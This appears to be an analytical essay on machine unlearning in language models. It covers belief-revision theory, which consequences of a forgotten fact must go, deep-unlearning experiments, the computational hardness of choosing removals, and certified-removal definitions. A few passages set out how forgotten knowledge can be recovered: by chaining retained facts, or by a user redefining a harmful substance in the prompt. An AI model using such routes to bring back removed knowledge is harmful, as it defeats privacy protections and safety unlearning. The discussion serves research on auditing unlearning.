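Computer scientists had already built programs that worked this way. In the late 1970s, Doyle's *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* described a system that stored the deductions behind a program's beliefs and used them to update those beliefs. He later explained in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) that each recorded reason lists the beliefs it relies on and the conclusion it supports. The system keeps a belief as long as at least one non-circular argument leads to it from the basic beliefs, and then drops it.

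Doyle also sets out objections from the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Peter Gärdenfors. People rarely remember why they believe something, and they often go on believing it after the original evidence has been destroyed. Harman thought this was reasonable, because a person may keep a belief until there is a special reason to give it up. Gärdenfors argued that keeping track of reasons isn't worth the effort, since people seldom have to withdraw one. Doyle disputed how much effort it takes, and noted that a useful computer system need not reason as people do.

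Gärdenfors also argued that AGM can already distinguish supported consequences from unsupported ones if it ranks beliefs by how entrenched they are, meaning how reluctant the believer should be to give them up. In his example, someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If that person gives up the belief about rain, the belief about the hat goes too if rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat, but stays if he wears one anyway. The ranking can therefore largely replace recorded reasons, but somebody still has to supply it.

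Language models don't come with a list of reasons or a ranking, and their answers may not reveal what depends on what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will back the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does, so he infers her vote. When they learn that the party won't back it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to. Before the news, they would have given the same answers to questions about the party and about Smith.

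### Three standards for one question

These views suggest three standards for unlearning. A developer could try to remove every consequence of the target fact, only those that nothing else supports, or none. The table shows how a model should answer under each standard when a user asks which continent Cruise's country is on.

| Standard | If the model knows the continent only through his citizenship | If the model also learned the continent separately |
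|---|---|---|
| Remove every consequence | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| Remove unsupported consequences | "I don't know" | "North America" |
| Remove none | "North America" | "North America" |

Yang and colleagues adopt the first standard in FaithUn. So do Choi and colleagues, although they concede that it is debatable.

### How much does the continent reveal?

The main worry about leaving consequences in place is that they help someone guess the target. Suppose a user considers 195 countries equally likely to be Cruise's. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 195, or about 7.6 bits, where a bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the possibilities. North America has 23 countries, so once the user knows the continent, log₂ 23 or about 4.5 bits remain. The continent has revealed

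log₂ 195 − log₂ 23 = log₂(195 / 23) ≈ 3.1 bits

The continent provides about 40% of the information needed to identify the country. Keeping it leaves 22 possible worlds in which the country is not the United States, compared with 194 if it is removed. The chance of guessing correctly therefore rises from 1 in 195 to 1 in 23, which still leaves the country well hidden.

But equal odds are unrealistic for a Hollywood star. A user might already give the United States a 50% chance and the other 22 North American countries 5% between them. Learning the continent would then raise the chance of the United States to 50/55, or 91%. The user started one bit short of identifying the country, and the continent supplies 0.86 of that bit. Revealing the continent can therefore be harmless or nearly give away the country, depending on what the user already knows.

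Other consequences reveal more. Naming Washington as the capital of Cruise's country gives away all 7.6 bits, because only one country has that capital. Several vaguer answers can together reveal as much. Many countries are in North America, in many, people mainly speak English, and several use the US dollar, but only the United States fits all three descriptions.

### The case for each standard

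Removing every consequence doesn't require predicting what users know or which answers they will combine, or finding out where the model learned each consequence. It is also easy to test, since any correct answer about a consequence is a failure. For a private fact that could endanger someone, this caution may be worth the loss of some harmless knowledge.

Taken literally, though, the standard would leave a model with almost nothing. "Cruise is American" implies "Cruise is American or Paris is in France", which is true if either half is. To lose that sentence, the model would also have to lose "Paris is in France", which implies it too. The same argument applies to almost any other fact. Full meet contraction, an extreme form of AGM contraction, gives this result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it highly unrealistic. Yang and colleagues avoid this by counting only questions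 whose chain contains the target, but they make no allowance for a model that knows the answer from another source.

Removing only unsupported consequences handles that case better, because the model loses only what depended on the target and keeps what it learned from other sources. If it also learned from an unrelated article that Cruise is North American, a request to forget his citizenship gives no obvious reason to suppress that fact too. However, that fact can still help someone guess his citizenship. A developer would also need to know which consequences have other support, which nobody can determine from a model's answers.

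The best argument for removing none of the consequences is that forgetting a fact doesn't make it doubtful. People normally give up a belief because they learn something that counts against it. The reader of the Cleopatra novel had reason to doubt both children because the whole source was unreliable. When a developer makes a model forget Cruise's citizenship, Cruise is still American and his country is still in North America. Harman's special reason to give up the belief is missing, and removing more facts than necessary risks more collateral loss.

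That argument works only for true facts. If a model has learned a false claim that a man called George is a mass murderer, anything it has inferred from that claim is also suspect, and it should forget the inferences that have no other support.

Even when a forgotten fact is true, some of its consequences must be forgotten too. *Belief Revision and Relevance*, a 1991 paper, proposes that a change of belief should leave every irrelevant belief unchanged. In probability theory, one fact is usually called relevant to another if learning it changes the other's probability. Cruise's continent makes his American citizenship more likely, so this principle doesn't require the model to keep the continent. AGM doesn't require it to keep the capital of his country either. If the model keeps both "the capital of Cruise's country is Washington" and "Washington is the capital of the United States", the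 two still imply the target, which violates AGM's success postulate. The model has to lose one of them, and removing the sentence about Cruise does far less damage to its other knowledge.

To be logically consistent, a developer therefore has to remove at least the consequences that would restore the target, alone or in combination, unless they remove other facts instead. Beyond that minimum, removing every consequence that the remaining facts don't support is the easiest standard to defend in principle but the hardest to apply. Where secrecy matters, a developer may also have to remove some consequences that the remaining facts do support, because of what they reveal.

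## Can a forgotten fact be deduced from what the model still knows?

A forgotten fact can often be deduced from what the model still knows, at least when a person or another program does the deducing. Unlearning a fact tends to leave some of its supporting facts in place, and unlearning strong enough to remove those too destroys much unrelated knowledge. The evidence comes mainly from Wu and colleagues' experiment with invented families and from a later study of real facts that allows for uncertainty.

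Most of the tests described so far examine what follows from the target fact. A test of deduction has to work backwards, from the target to the facts that imply it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that this difference also separates the deduction problem from knowledge editing. Qian and colleagues likewise distinguish that problem from FaithUn's goal of removing a fact along with its variants.

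### When is a fact deeply unlearned?

Wu and colleagues count a fact as deeply unlearned when it no longer follows from the facts the model retains. Let K be the facts the model knew before unlearning, U the facts it has lost and t the target. Superficial unlearning requires only that t is in U. Deep unlearning requires

t ∉ Cn(K \ U)

where K \ U is what the model still knows and Cn is the deductive closure, here under a fixed list of rules. This is essentially AGM's success postulate, applied to a model and a particular set of rules.

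Suppose the model knows six facts:

- Camila's child is Wyatt (the target).
- Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Wyatt was born in Oregon.
- Xavier is a pilot.

If the developer removes only the target, it can still be deduced from the fact that Camila is Wyatt's mother, or from the marriage and Xavier's fatherhood together. The developer therefore has to remove the target, the motherhood and either the marriage or the fatherhood. Either choice gives a minimal deep unlearning set, which is a set of facts that prevents the deduction only if all of them are removed.

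Since either set will do, Wu and colleagues compare what the model has lost with whichever minimal set, M, it comes closest to:

recall = max |U ∩ M| / |M|

accuracy = |K \ (U ∪ M)| / |K \ M|

Recall is the share of the minimal set that the model has lost, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that it has kept. Suppose unlearning removes three facts (the target, the motherhood and Wyatt's birthplace). The model has then lost two of the three facts in either minimal set and kept two of the three outside it, so recall and accuracy are both 67%.

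At a recall of 67%, the model still retains the marriage and the fatherhood, so the target can be deduced from them. The target remains deducible at any recall below 100%, because blocking the deduction requires removing every fact in at least one minimal set. Recall therefore measures how close a method came to success, not whether it succeeded. A revised version of the paper adds a measure called Success-DU, presumably for this reason.

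### One fact among 700

The invented world has 100 people, 400 facts about their family relations, 300 facts about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules. Wu and colleagues trained four models until they had memorised the facts, then made them forget one fact at a time. They repeated this for 55 facts, five from each of 11 family relations, and varied the strength of each unlearning method. Stronger unlearning raises recall but lowers accuracy. The table shows the percentage of other facts that the models kept when recall was at least 80%.

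| Method | GPT-2 XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 66 | 62 | 77 | 72 |
| NPO | 53 | 41 | 69 | 74 |
| Task vector | 56 | 56 | 64 | 63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 13 | 21 | 7 | 19 |

No method reached 80% on both measures with any model. The best result, 77%, still means losing roughly 160 other facts to remove one. At a recall of 80%, it may still be possible to deduce the target fact from those that remain.

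Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage, so the extra damage comes from having to remove its supporting facts too. For some targets, the model has to lose more than ten facts. The Who's Harry Potter method did worst because it lowers only the probabilities of words that the overtrained copy favours more than the original model does. Once it had done that, raising its strength setting to 100 million removed nothing more.

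The damage wasn't random, however. Deleting facts at random until 80% of a minimal set was gone would leave only about 20% of the other facts, or somewhat more because recall uses the most favourable set. Gradient ascent kept far more, probably because it mostly removed facts that resembled the target, whether or not they supported it. On the two Llama models, it kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family ones.

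Two features of the experiment may make the methods look worse than they are. Wu and colleagues used no retain set and trained the models only on the target, so the training didn't indicate which other facts to remove or keep. They also had to search for the minimal sets and may have missed some, although they found between 6 and 17 for more than half of the targets. If a model came closer to a missed set than to any they found, its true recall was higher than the measured one.

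The revised paper renames its data on invented families Eval-DU and adds a test on real facts from MQuAKE, where the target can be deduced in a single step. It again concludes that existing methods either fail to unlearn deeply or remove too many unrelated facts. The problem therefore also occurs with real facts and single-step deductions.

### Clues that fall short of proof

Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, but this doesn't prove that Wyatt is Camila's child, since he could be her stepson. Other clues are weaker still. When Wu and colleagues generated their families, they gave people their father's surname and usually made a child's birthplace the same as a parent's. So even if a model forgets who Wyatt's father is, the name "Wyatt Ross" suggests Xavier Ross, and Xavier's marriage then suggests that Camila is Wyatt's mother. Recall is calculated from only the listed rules,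 so a method could score 100% and still leave the model enough clues for a good guess.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the rules with a judgement of how strongly the remaining facts support the target. In one of their examples, a person oversees a company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs executive decisions. No single one of these facts shows that the person is the chief executive, but someone infers it from all three.

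They also treated a model's knowledge as a matter of degree. They asked the model whether a triple was correct, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers, and measured its uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each answer. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. The researchers counted a fact as known if "Yes" was the most likely answer and the entropy was at most 1, which is its value when the probability is split evenly between "Yes" and one other answer. Before applying this test, they adjusted the probabilities to match how often the model was right. For Llama, this reduced the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 0.475 to 0.031.

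To find the supporting facts, the researchers used YAGO3-10, a knowledge graph with over a million triples drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Starting from the target's subject, they took nearby entities from the graph, asked the model about possible relations between them and followed the facts it accepted. They kept paths of up to three facts that led to the target's object. The facts on these paths form the supporting subgraph, along with the target itself if the model still accepts it.

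OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini then judged how well the subgraph supported the target, using only the facts supplied and their entropies. Its scale ran from 0, for no logical connection, to 5, for very strong support, and a score of 3 or more meant that one could reasonably infer the target. From these scores, Wei and colleagues calculated an unlearning effectiveness score:

effectiveness = average of (score before − score after) / score before

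If the judge scores a target 5 before unlearning and 3 afterwards, the effectiveness for that target is 0.4. A value of 1 means nothing left in the subgraph supports the target, 0 means the score did not change, and a negative value means the target has become easier to infer.

### How much do the supporting facts add?

Wei and colleagues used five methods to make Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B forget 200 facts each. These included random labels, which trains the model on random words instead of the right answers, and NegGrad+ and SCRUB, which also train it on facts to keep. They presented the targets either as sentences or as yes-or-no questions, and either adjusted all the model's weights or trained a small add-on (LoRA). For each of the 40 resulting settings, they calculated effectiveness twice, once using the whole subgraph and once using only the target and its entropy.

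The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the percentage of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

| Model and method | Effectiveness, target only | Effectiveness, whole subgraph | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO (questions, LoRA) | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6 |
| Llama, SCRUB (questions, all weights) | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5 |
| Llama, SCRUB (sentences, LoRA) | 0.211 | 0.033 | 99.7 |
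| Qwen, NegGrad+ (sentences, all weights) | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent (questions, LoRA) | 0.474 | 0.289 | 92.9 |
| Qwen, SCRUB (questions, all weights) | 0.963 | 0.941 | 60.7 |

Effectiveness fell by at least 20% in 33 of the 40 settings when the judge saw the whole subgraph, and by more than 30% in 27 of them. These percentages can exaggerate the difference. With random labels on Llama, one drop of 74% was only from 0.027 to 0.007. The median absolute drop across all settings was about 0.08 on a scale that ends at 1, and only one drop was larger than 0.2.

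Most of the low scores occurred simply because the models hadn't forgotten the target. Effectiveness was below 0.5 in 28 settings even when the judge considered the target alone. Supporting facts did add leakage, but generally less than came through the target itself. This extra leakage also tended to be small where unlearning had damaged many neighbouring facts, since that damage removes supporting facts too.

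One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy of this fact from 0.252 to 1.127, above the cut-off. But the model retained the facts that B+H is known for Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.512, up from 0.134) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (0.441, up from 0.110). The judge could infer the target from these two facts. This is a reasonable guess, but B+H could equally be known for designing another of the company's buildings.

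Some of the facts that helped deduce forgotten facts were ones in which Llama had fairly low confidence. When Wei and colleagues included only facts with higher confidence, unlearning appeared more effective. A developer who checks only high-confidence facts may therefore miss some ways to deduce a forgotten fact.

How to add up uncertain facts is a further problem. Wang and colleagues, whose follow-up study found that targets also remained inferable in the larger Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, treat a path as being as strong as its weakest fact. If a path consists of two independent facts, each with an 80% chance of being true, its strength by this measure is 80%, but the chance that both are true is only 64%. The measure also considers each path separately. If two independent paths each have a 64% chance of holding, the chance that at least one does is

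1 − (1 − 0.64)² ≈ 0.87

So a developer could weaken each path until it seems safe, yet the paths together could still provide strong evidence for the target fact. To account for this, o4-mini's instructions were to give a higher score when several paths supported the target.

### Is the judge reliable?

Wei and colleagues compared the judge, o4-mini, with three PhD students on 50 targets, after hiding random facts from the subgraphs to vary the strength of the evidence. The average scores were strongly correlated. The researchers also read the judge's reasoning on all 50 targets and found no case where it used outside knowledge.

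Some disagreements were human mistakes. One person gave a score of 0 for the location of Gmina Cybinka, a Polish district, although the target fact was among the 47 facts in the subgraph. Subgraphs with 50 to 100 facts were especially hard for people to search.

In another case, o4-mini gave a score of only 1 to the fact that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina, while a person gave it 4. The person had found a chain that the judge missed: Mooresville is in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County is in Pineville, and Pineville is in Iredell County. The conclusion is true, but the chain relies on false links. The middle one puts a county inside a town, and Pineville is in Mecklenburg County, not Iredell. The higher score was still right, because the instructions require the judge to accept everything in the subgraph. But a user who noticed the mistakes would have little reason to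 trust the conclusion, so some of the measured leakage may be of no practical use.

### Who does the deducing?

The unlearned models didn't have to deduce anything in either experiment. Wu and colleagues worked out what followed from the rules, and Wei and colleagues used a judge that reasons much better than the models they were testing. One could object that an unlearned model hasn't kept a fact if a better reasoning model has to deduce it.

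Wei and colleagues chose a strong judge to represent a determined adversary. Someone could get the supporting facts about Camila's family from the model and give them to a stronger model, which could deduce the forgotten fact. Camila would still lose her privacy, so for a request like hers, it shouldn't matter which model does the reasoning.

But the judge had help that many users wouldn't have. The search kept only paths that ended at the right answer, and the judge saw the complete target and only had to say whether it followed. Someone trying to find out which building B+H created wouldn't know to look for Brookfield Place and would have to choose among all the buildings Brookfield Office Properties owns. The experiment is closer to testing whether a user who already suspects the fact could confirm it. To test whether a user could discover the fact, researchers would have to hide the object,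 include facts that point to other answers, and ask the judge to name the right one.

The yes-or-no questions help in the same way, because a model may confirm a suggested fact that it would never generate on its own. Wei and colleagues tried asking models to pick from a list the relations between two entities, but the models often chose relations that didn't exist.

An unlearned model might also make the deduction itself. Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that it would usually need to write out its reasoning to combine facts it had learned separately. Even if it did, training it not to answer "Wyatt" might stop it from stating a conclusion whose premises it had just written down. Asking the same unlearned model for the supporting facts, and then for what follows from them, would show how often this happens.

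## Why can nobody list everything that must be forgotten with a fact?

Nobody can fully extract what a model knows, and computing the smallest set of facts to remove is difficult. Better methods could reduce these practical problems, but others would remain even with a perfect inventory of the model's knowledge. Someone would still have to decide which supporting facts to remove and how weak a clue the developer can ignore, because logic doesn't settle either choice. A complete list would also depend on what the model's users already know, and nobody can account for everything they might know.

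### Choosing which supporting facts to remove

To protect Camila Flores, a developer could remove either her marriage or Xavier's fatherhood. The choice gets harder when several deductions share facts. Suppose a target t follows from any of these three pairs:

{a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d}

Besides t itself, the developer has to remove at least one fact from each pair. Removing only a leaves {b, d}, removing only b leaves {a, c}, and removing c and d leaves {a, b}. Three removals block every deduction without including an unnecessary fact:

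- {a, b}, which keeps c and d
- {a, d}, which keeps b and c
- {b, c}, which keeps a and d

All three removals satisfy AGM's success postulate and are the same size, so preferring smaller removals doesn't help to choose between them. If all four facts are true, checking their truth doesn't help either. Even in principle, logic alone can't determine the choice, which has to depend on something else, such as how useful each fact is or whom it concerns.

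Wang and colleagues, in their work on supporting facts, add up the model's confidence in the facts each removal would delete and choose the removal with the lowest total. If the confidences of a, b, c and d are 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the totals for the three removals are 1.5, 1.7 and 1.3, so the developer would remove b and c. This gives a definite answer, but confidence is a crude guide to what people would miss, because a model may have higher confidence in a piece of trivia than in an important fact.

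### Finding the smallest removal

Four facts allow 16 possible removals, which anyone can check by hand, but 50 facts allow more than a quadrillion. This is the hitting-set problem, in which the goal is to find the smallest group of items that includes at least one from each set in a collection. It is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. It remains NP-hard even when every set has only two members, so keeping the deductions short doesn't remove the difficulty.

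Database researchers met the same problem when they tried to delete a record that a program derived from other records. *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2002) discusses a database with one table of users and their groups and another of groups and their files. A query combines the two tables to show which users can open which files.

Suppose Ann can open the budget through two groups, Finance and Managers. To end her access, an administrator must, for each group, either remove Ann or withdraw the group's access to the budget, which gives four possible combinations. Removing Ann from Finance might also end her access to the invoices, and withdrawing a group's access might stop her colleagues from opening the budget.

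Buneman and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any deletion in such a database removes one derived record and leaves all the others in place. Finding the fewest records to delete is much easier in this case. The links from Ann through her groups to the budget form a network, and a standard method called minimum cut finds the fewest links that must be removed to break every route. For more complicated queries, finding the smallest deletion is also NP-hard. Buneman and colleagues proved this by showing that any hitting-set problem can be rewritten as a deletion problem.

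The difference matters for unlearning because Wang and colleagues also use a minimum cut. Their method chooses which facts to remove by minimising their total weight, but the weights don't account for other conclusions that depended on those facts. Minimising the loss of those conclusions is a separate problem and can be much harder.

Still, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and ordinary ones are often manageable. Makhija and Gatterbauer (2024), in *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?*, write deletion problems in a form that general-purpose software can solve. For the example with three pairs, let each letter be 1 if the developer removes that fact and 0 otherwise. The task is then to

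minimise a + b + c + d, subject to a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + d ≥ 1.

The software first solves the problem with fractions allowed, which is easy, and then looks for a whole-number answer. Makhija and Gatterbauer proved that for every type of query already known to be easy, the best answer in their formulation is a whole-number one even when fractions are allowed. In one experiment, their formulation took under 20 seconds, compared with over three hours for a more obvious one.

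The unlearning problems studied so far are small. Wang and colleagues' reference graph of the Harry Potter books contained about 30 supporting paths per target, which such software should usually handle. Wu and colleagues note that finding the minimal set closest to what a model has lost can be NP-hard too, but their random search still found several sets for most targets. Computing the smallest removal is a practical obstacle, but finding the deductions is probably a more serious one, because the software can only work with those that somebody has already found.

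### How weak a clue counts?

A fixed list of rules makes it clear whether a target follows from other facts, but most everyday inferences are only probable. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. It is reasonable to infer from these that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but not certain, because a meteorite can also leave a crater.

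Wei and colleagues therefore define a model as having forgotten a target if a judge's score for how strongly the remaining facts support it is no higher than a threshold, γ. The definition leaves γ to be chosen, and the right value depends on how much harm a correct guess would do.

They also need a cut-off for deciding what the model knows. Their entropy limit of 1 always admits a fact if the model gives "Yes" a probability of at least 0.77, and can admit one at as little as 0.50, depending on how the model divides the rest between "No" and "Unknown". Halving the limit to 0.5 raises the minimum from 0.50 to about 0.89, which would exclude some uncertain facts that can still help someone infer the target.

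Weak clues, like supporting paths, can also add up to strong evidence, which a separate cut-off for each clue would miss. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that Wyatt is Camila's child. That person then learns seven independent facts, such as that the two live on the same street, each of which doubles the odds. The first raises the chance to about 2%, but all seven together raise it to about 56%:

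(1/99) × 2⁷ = 128/99, and 128 / (128 + 99) ≈ 0.56

If a developer removed only the clues that at least tripled the odds, all seven would remain. A lower cut-off would remove them, along with every other fact of similar strength. With no cut-off, the developer would have to remove anything that made the target even slightly more likely, such as the fact that Camila once lived in Oregon. Better measurement would show how strong each clue is, but the developer would still have to decide where to set the cut-off.

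### Finding out what a model knows

Wei and colleagues point out that a model has no catalogue of its entities or relations, so developers can't search one for clues. The researchers instead took candidates from the YAGO3-10 knowledge graph, whose 123,182 entities and 37 types of relation could form about 560 billion triples. Testing all of them at a thousand per second would take almost 18 years, even with only one wording of each question. It would also miss anything the model knows about people and places outside the graph, probably including most private individuals.

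Wang and colleagues tried to search a model's knowledge without such a graph. They asked the model about the target's subject, collected the names in its answers and asked about those in turn. Because the answers might leave out connections stored in the model, they also decoded names from its hidden states. On Gemma 4 31B, this increased the number of valid supporting paths from 828 to 1,376.

The search found at least one path for 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen3.5-27B. But a developer needs to find every path, because any one left could reveal the target. Using their reference graph of the books, Wang and colleagues found 2,794 paths for Gemma, about twice as many as without it, and 3,197 for Qwen, compared with 2,618. Even these counts are incomplete, because they include only paths in the graph. The researchers call an exhaustive search infeasible. This is a practical obstacle,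 and their results show that better search methods can reduce it.

There are also endless ways to describe an entity. Camila, for example, is "Xavier's wife" and "the wife of Wyatt's father". If everyone a model knows about is linked to ten other people, each person has up to ten descriptions with one link, 100 with two and 1,000 with three.

A developer can't list every description of Camila but can cover them all with a rule, such as "any description that picks out Camila", just as "even number" covers infinitely many numbers. Applying the rule is harder than stating it. For example, whether "the tallest teacher at the school" picks out Camila depends on the height of every other teacher there, which the developer may not know.

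### What users already know

Even if a developer found every supporting path and removed one of the minimal sets, a user could still supply a missing fact. If the developer removes a and d from the earlier example, b and c remain. A user who knows a can combine it with b or c to get the target, and one who knows d can combine it with b.

The same is true of any minimal set. Every fact in it is necessary to block the deduction, so putting any one of them back makes the target deducible again. To protect the target from a user who knows one of the missing facts, the developer would have to remove two facts from every supporting set. In the example, that means removing all four. Protecting it from users who know more would require removing even more facts, and if a deduction needs only two facts, no removal can protect the target from a user who knows both.

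In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how users can bring back forgotten knowledge through the prompt. Their example is a model that has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer can remove the concept of a tiger completely, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

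Their more serious example is a model that has never seen the word "bomb" but knows chemistry. A user could describe a substance with the right properties under another name and ask how to make it. Even retraining the model without any text that mentions bombs wouldn't prevent this. Shumailov and colleagues add that it is hard to foresee what a model can infer from harmless knowledge.

They present an argument and illustrations rather than an experiment, so they don't show how often such attacks work. An attacker must also know enough to write the description, and a model that lacks the detailed chemistry may still not help much. Unlearning could therefore make an attack harder but not impossible.

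Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude privacy from their argument, but part of it applies there too. If a user tells the model that Wyatt is Camila's child, the model hasn't revealed the target. But if the user says only that Camila is married to Xavier, perhaps from a wedding announcement, and the model adds that Xavier is Wyatt's father, the model has helped reveal it. A model that can search the web might find the announcement by itself.

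Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. Filters have limits too, because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context. A refusal can also reveal information, for example by confirming to an attacker that a particular chemical recipe is dangerous.

### Why outside information defeats any list

The most general argument comes from research on statistical databases, which publish facts about groups while trying to protect individuals. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that people should learn nothing about an individual from such a database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can guarantee this.

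Dwork illustrates the problem by supposing that the height of the radio presenter Terry Gross is a secret. A database gives the average height of women of different nationalities. Someone who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use it to work out her exact height. The remark reveals little without the database, and the database may contain nothing about Gross.

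The proof constructs a similar remark for almost any useful database. People can learn something from a useful database that they couldn't have predicted, and they can use that information to compute a string of digits that looks random to anyone without access. Suppose the string is 0110 and the secret, written in binary, is 1011. Someone who knows both compares them digit by digit and writes 1 wherever they differ and 0 elsewhere, which gives the hint 1101. The hint is useless alone, but anyone who has the database can compute 0110, compare it with the hint in the same way and recover 1011.

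The person who writes this hint already knows the secret, and Dwork and Naor (2010) admit in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that the adversary in the proof is "arguably contrived". They think the result shows that a useful database can't prevent every disclosure when people have other information, because "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They still see a point in limiting disclosure.

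Dwork's theorem is about statistical databases and doesn't automatically apply to language models, but the same kind of leak can happen because a useful model also gives people information they couldn't have predicted. Suppose a neighbour writes online that Camila lives two doors from the oldest bakery in Salem, and the model can give the bakery's address. Anyone who combines the two can work out roughly where she lives, even if her name never appeared in the model's training data. No reasonable forget set for Camila would include the bakery. If the neighbour had mentioned a church instead, the developer would have had to remove the church's address.

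To rule out every such combination in advance, a developer would have to remove almost everything useful. This limits what any list can achieve in principle, but it doesn't show that such leaks are common or that the model is to blame for them. Dwork's solution was to limit only the extra risk that comes from including a person's data.

### Asking for something limited

One reply is that a request to forget doesn't have to cover everything. It can set limits that a developer can meet and an auditor can check. Wang and colleagues' definition works this way. For a chosen list of supporting paths, it requires

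confidence in the target ≤ γ, and for every listed path, confidence in its weakest fact ≤ γ.

Wei and colleagues also limit their search to paths of up to three facts. A limit is necessary because the number of paths grows very quickly with their length. If every entity has 20 links, a given starting point has 8,000 paths of three links and 160,000 of four.

Camila's request might use the limits in this table, each of which leaves something out.

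| Limit | Possible wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | Family, address and school | Clues of other kinds, such as a shared surname |
| Path length | Up to three facts | Longer deductions |
| Confidence | Facts the model holds with a confidence above 0.5 | Less certain facts that still help someone guess |
| Search | A named method and reference graph | Paths that the method misses |
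| User's knowledge | No facts supplied by the user or the web | Deductions that combine the model's knowledge with other sources |

Nobody could carry out or check an instruction to remove everything connected with a fact, so a limited request is much more useful. It should also let two auditors who follow the same procedure reach similar results. But passing the audit would mean only that the auditors found no leak within the limits, and a developer who sets the limits could choose ones that are easy to meet. The person making the request, or a regulator, would therefore need to help set them.

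## What would a model retrained without the data still infer?

A model retrained without the documents that state a fact may still infer the fact from other documents. The standard definition of unlearning allows this because it requires only that an unlearned model match the retrained reference, a model trained without the forget set. It is less clear how often real models make such inferences. In one experiment, models worked out a hidden fact from thousands of consistent clues, but in another, models trained without most of the text on a dangerous topic learned little about it from the rest.

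### What counts as a match

In 2015, Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* gave the field its name. They wanted systems to forget a piece of data along with everything derived from it. In one case where this didn't happen, a member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The lab member's phone kept showing him news about the show even after he deleted the search.

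Cao and Yang measured the completeness of unlearning as the percentage of test inputs for which the unlearned system and a retrained one give the same prediction. The prediction doesn't have to be correct, so if the retrained system makes a mistake, the unlearned system should make it too.

Simple programs can exactly match a version retrained without the data. Some malware detectors, for instance, rely on counts, such as how many malicious programs contain a certain feature. A developer can make the detector forget one program by subtracting it from the counts. This took under a second for one detector, while retraining took more than a day. Language models have no such counts, because each adjustment of the weights during training depends on the earlier ones.

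Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so retraining twice can produce two different models. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, therefore compared probability distributions. Let A(D) be the model that a training method A produces from a dataset D, and let D₋ᵢ be the dataset without item i. A deletion method R is exact if

R(D, A(D), i) has the same distribution as A(D₋ᵢ)

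If 30% of the models that retraining could produce would name Wyatt Ross as Camila Flores's child, then 30% of the models the deletion method produces must do so too. Cao and Yang's weaker requirement was a match with any one of the possible retrained models.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allowed a small difference. For every set T of possible models, they required

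e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0 the match is exact. If ε is 0.1 and T contains the models that name Wyatt, the 30% can become anything from about 27% to 33%.

Guo and colleagues also explain why it isn't enough for the two models to have similar weights. A simple model might have a separate weight for each training example, which stays at zero if the example was never in the data. An unlearning method might shrink the weight for a forgotten example to 0.001. The model is then very close to the reference, but anyone who can see the weights can tell that the example was there. Guo and colleagues hide such traces by adding randomness to training.

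Their method works for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than language models. *Descent-to-Delete* and other later work use similar approximate definitions, and *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) still deals with generalized linear models, which are also fairly simple. For language models, researchers rely on benchmark scores instead, according to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

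These definitions let a model keep any inference that training on the remaining data would produce, without listing the ones it should lose. This resembles Doyle's reason maintenance, with documents in place of recorded reasons. The developer doesn't have to trace which facts support which, because retraining shows what the model still infers without the deleted text.

But matching a model retrained without the data doesn't guarantee secrecy. Ginart and colleagues point out that, under their definition, even a system that publishes its entire dataset could support deletion.

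### Deleting Camila's documents

Suppose a model's training data contains four documents about Camila's family:

| Document | What it states |
|---|---|
| Camila's blog post | Camila's child is Wyatt |
| News story based on the post | Wyatt's mother is Camila |
| Wedding announcement | Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and Xavier is a pilot |
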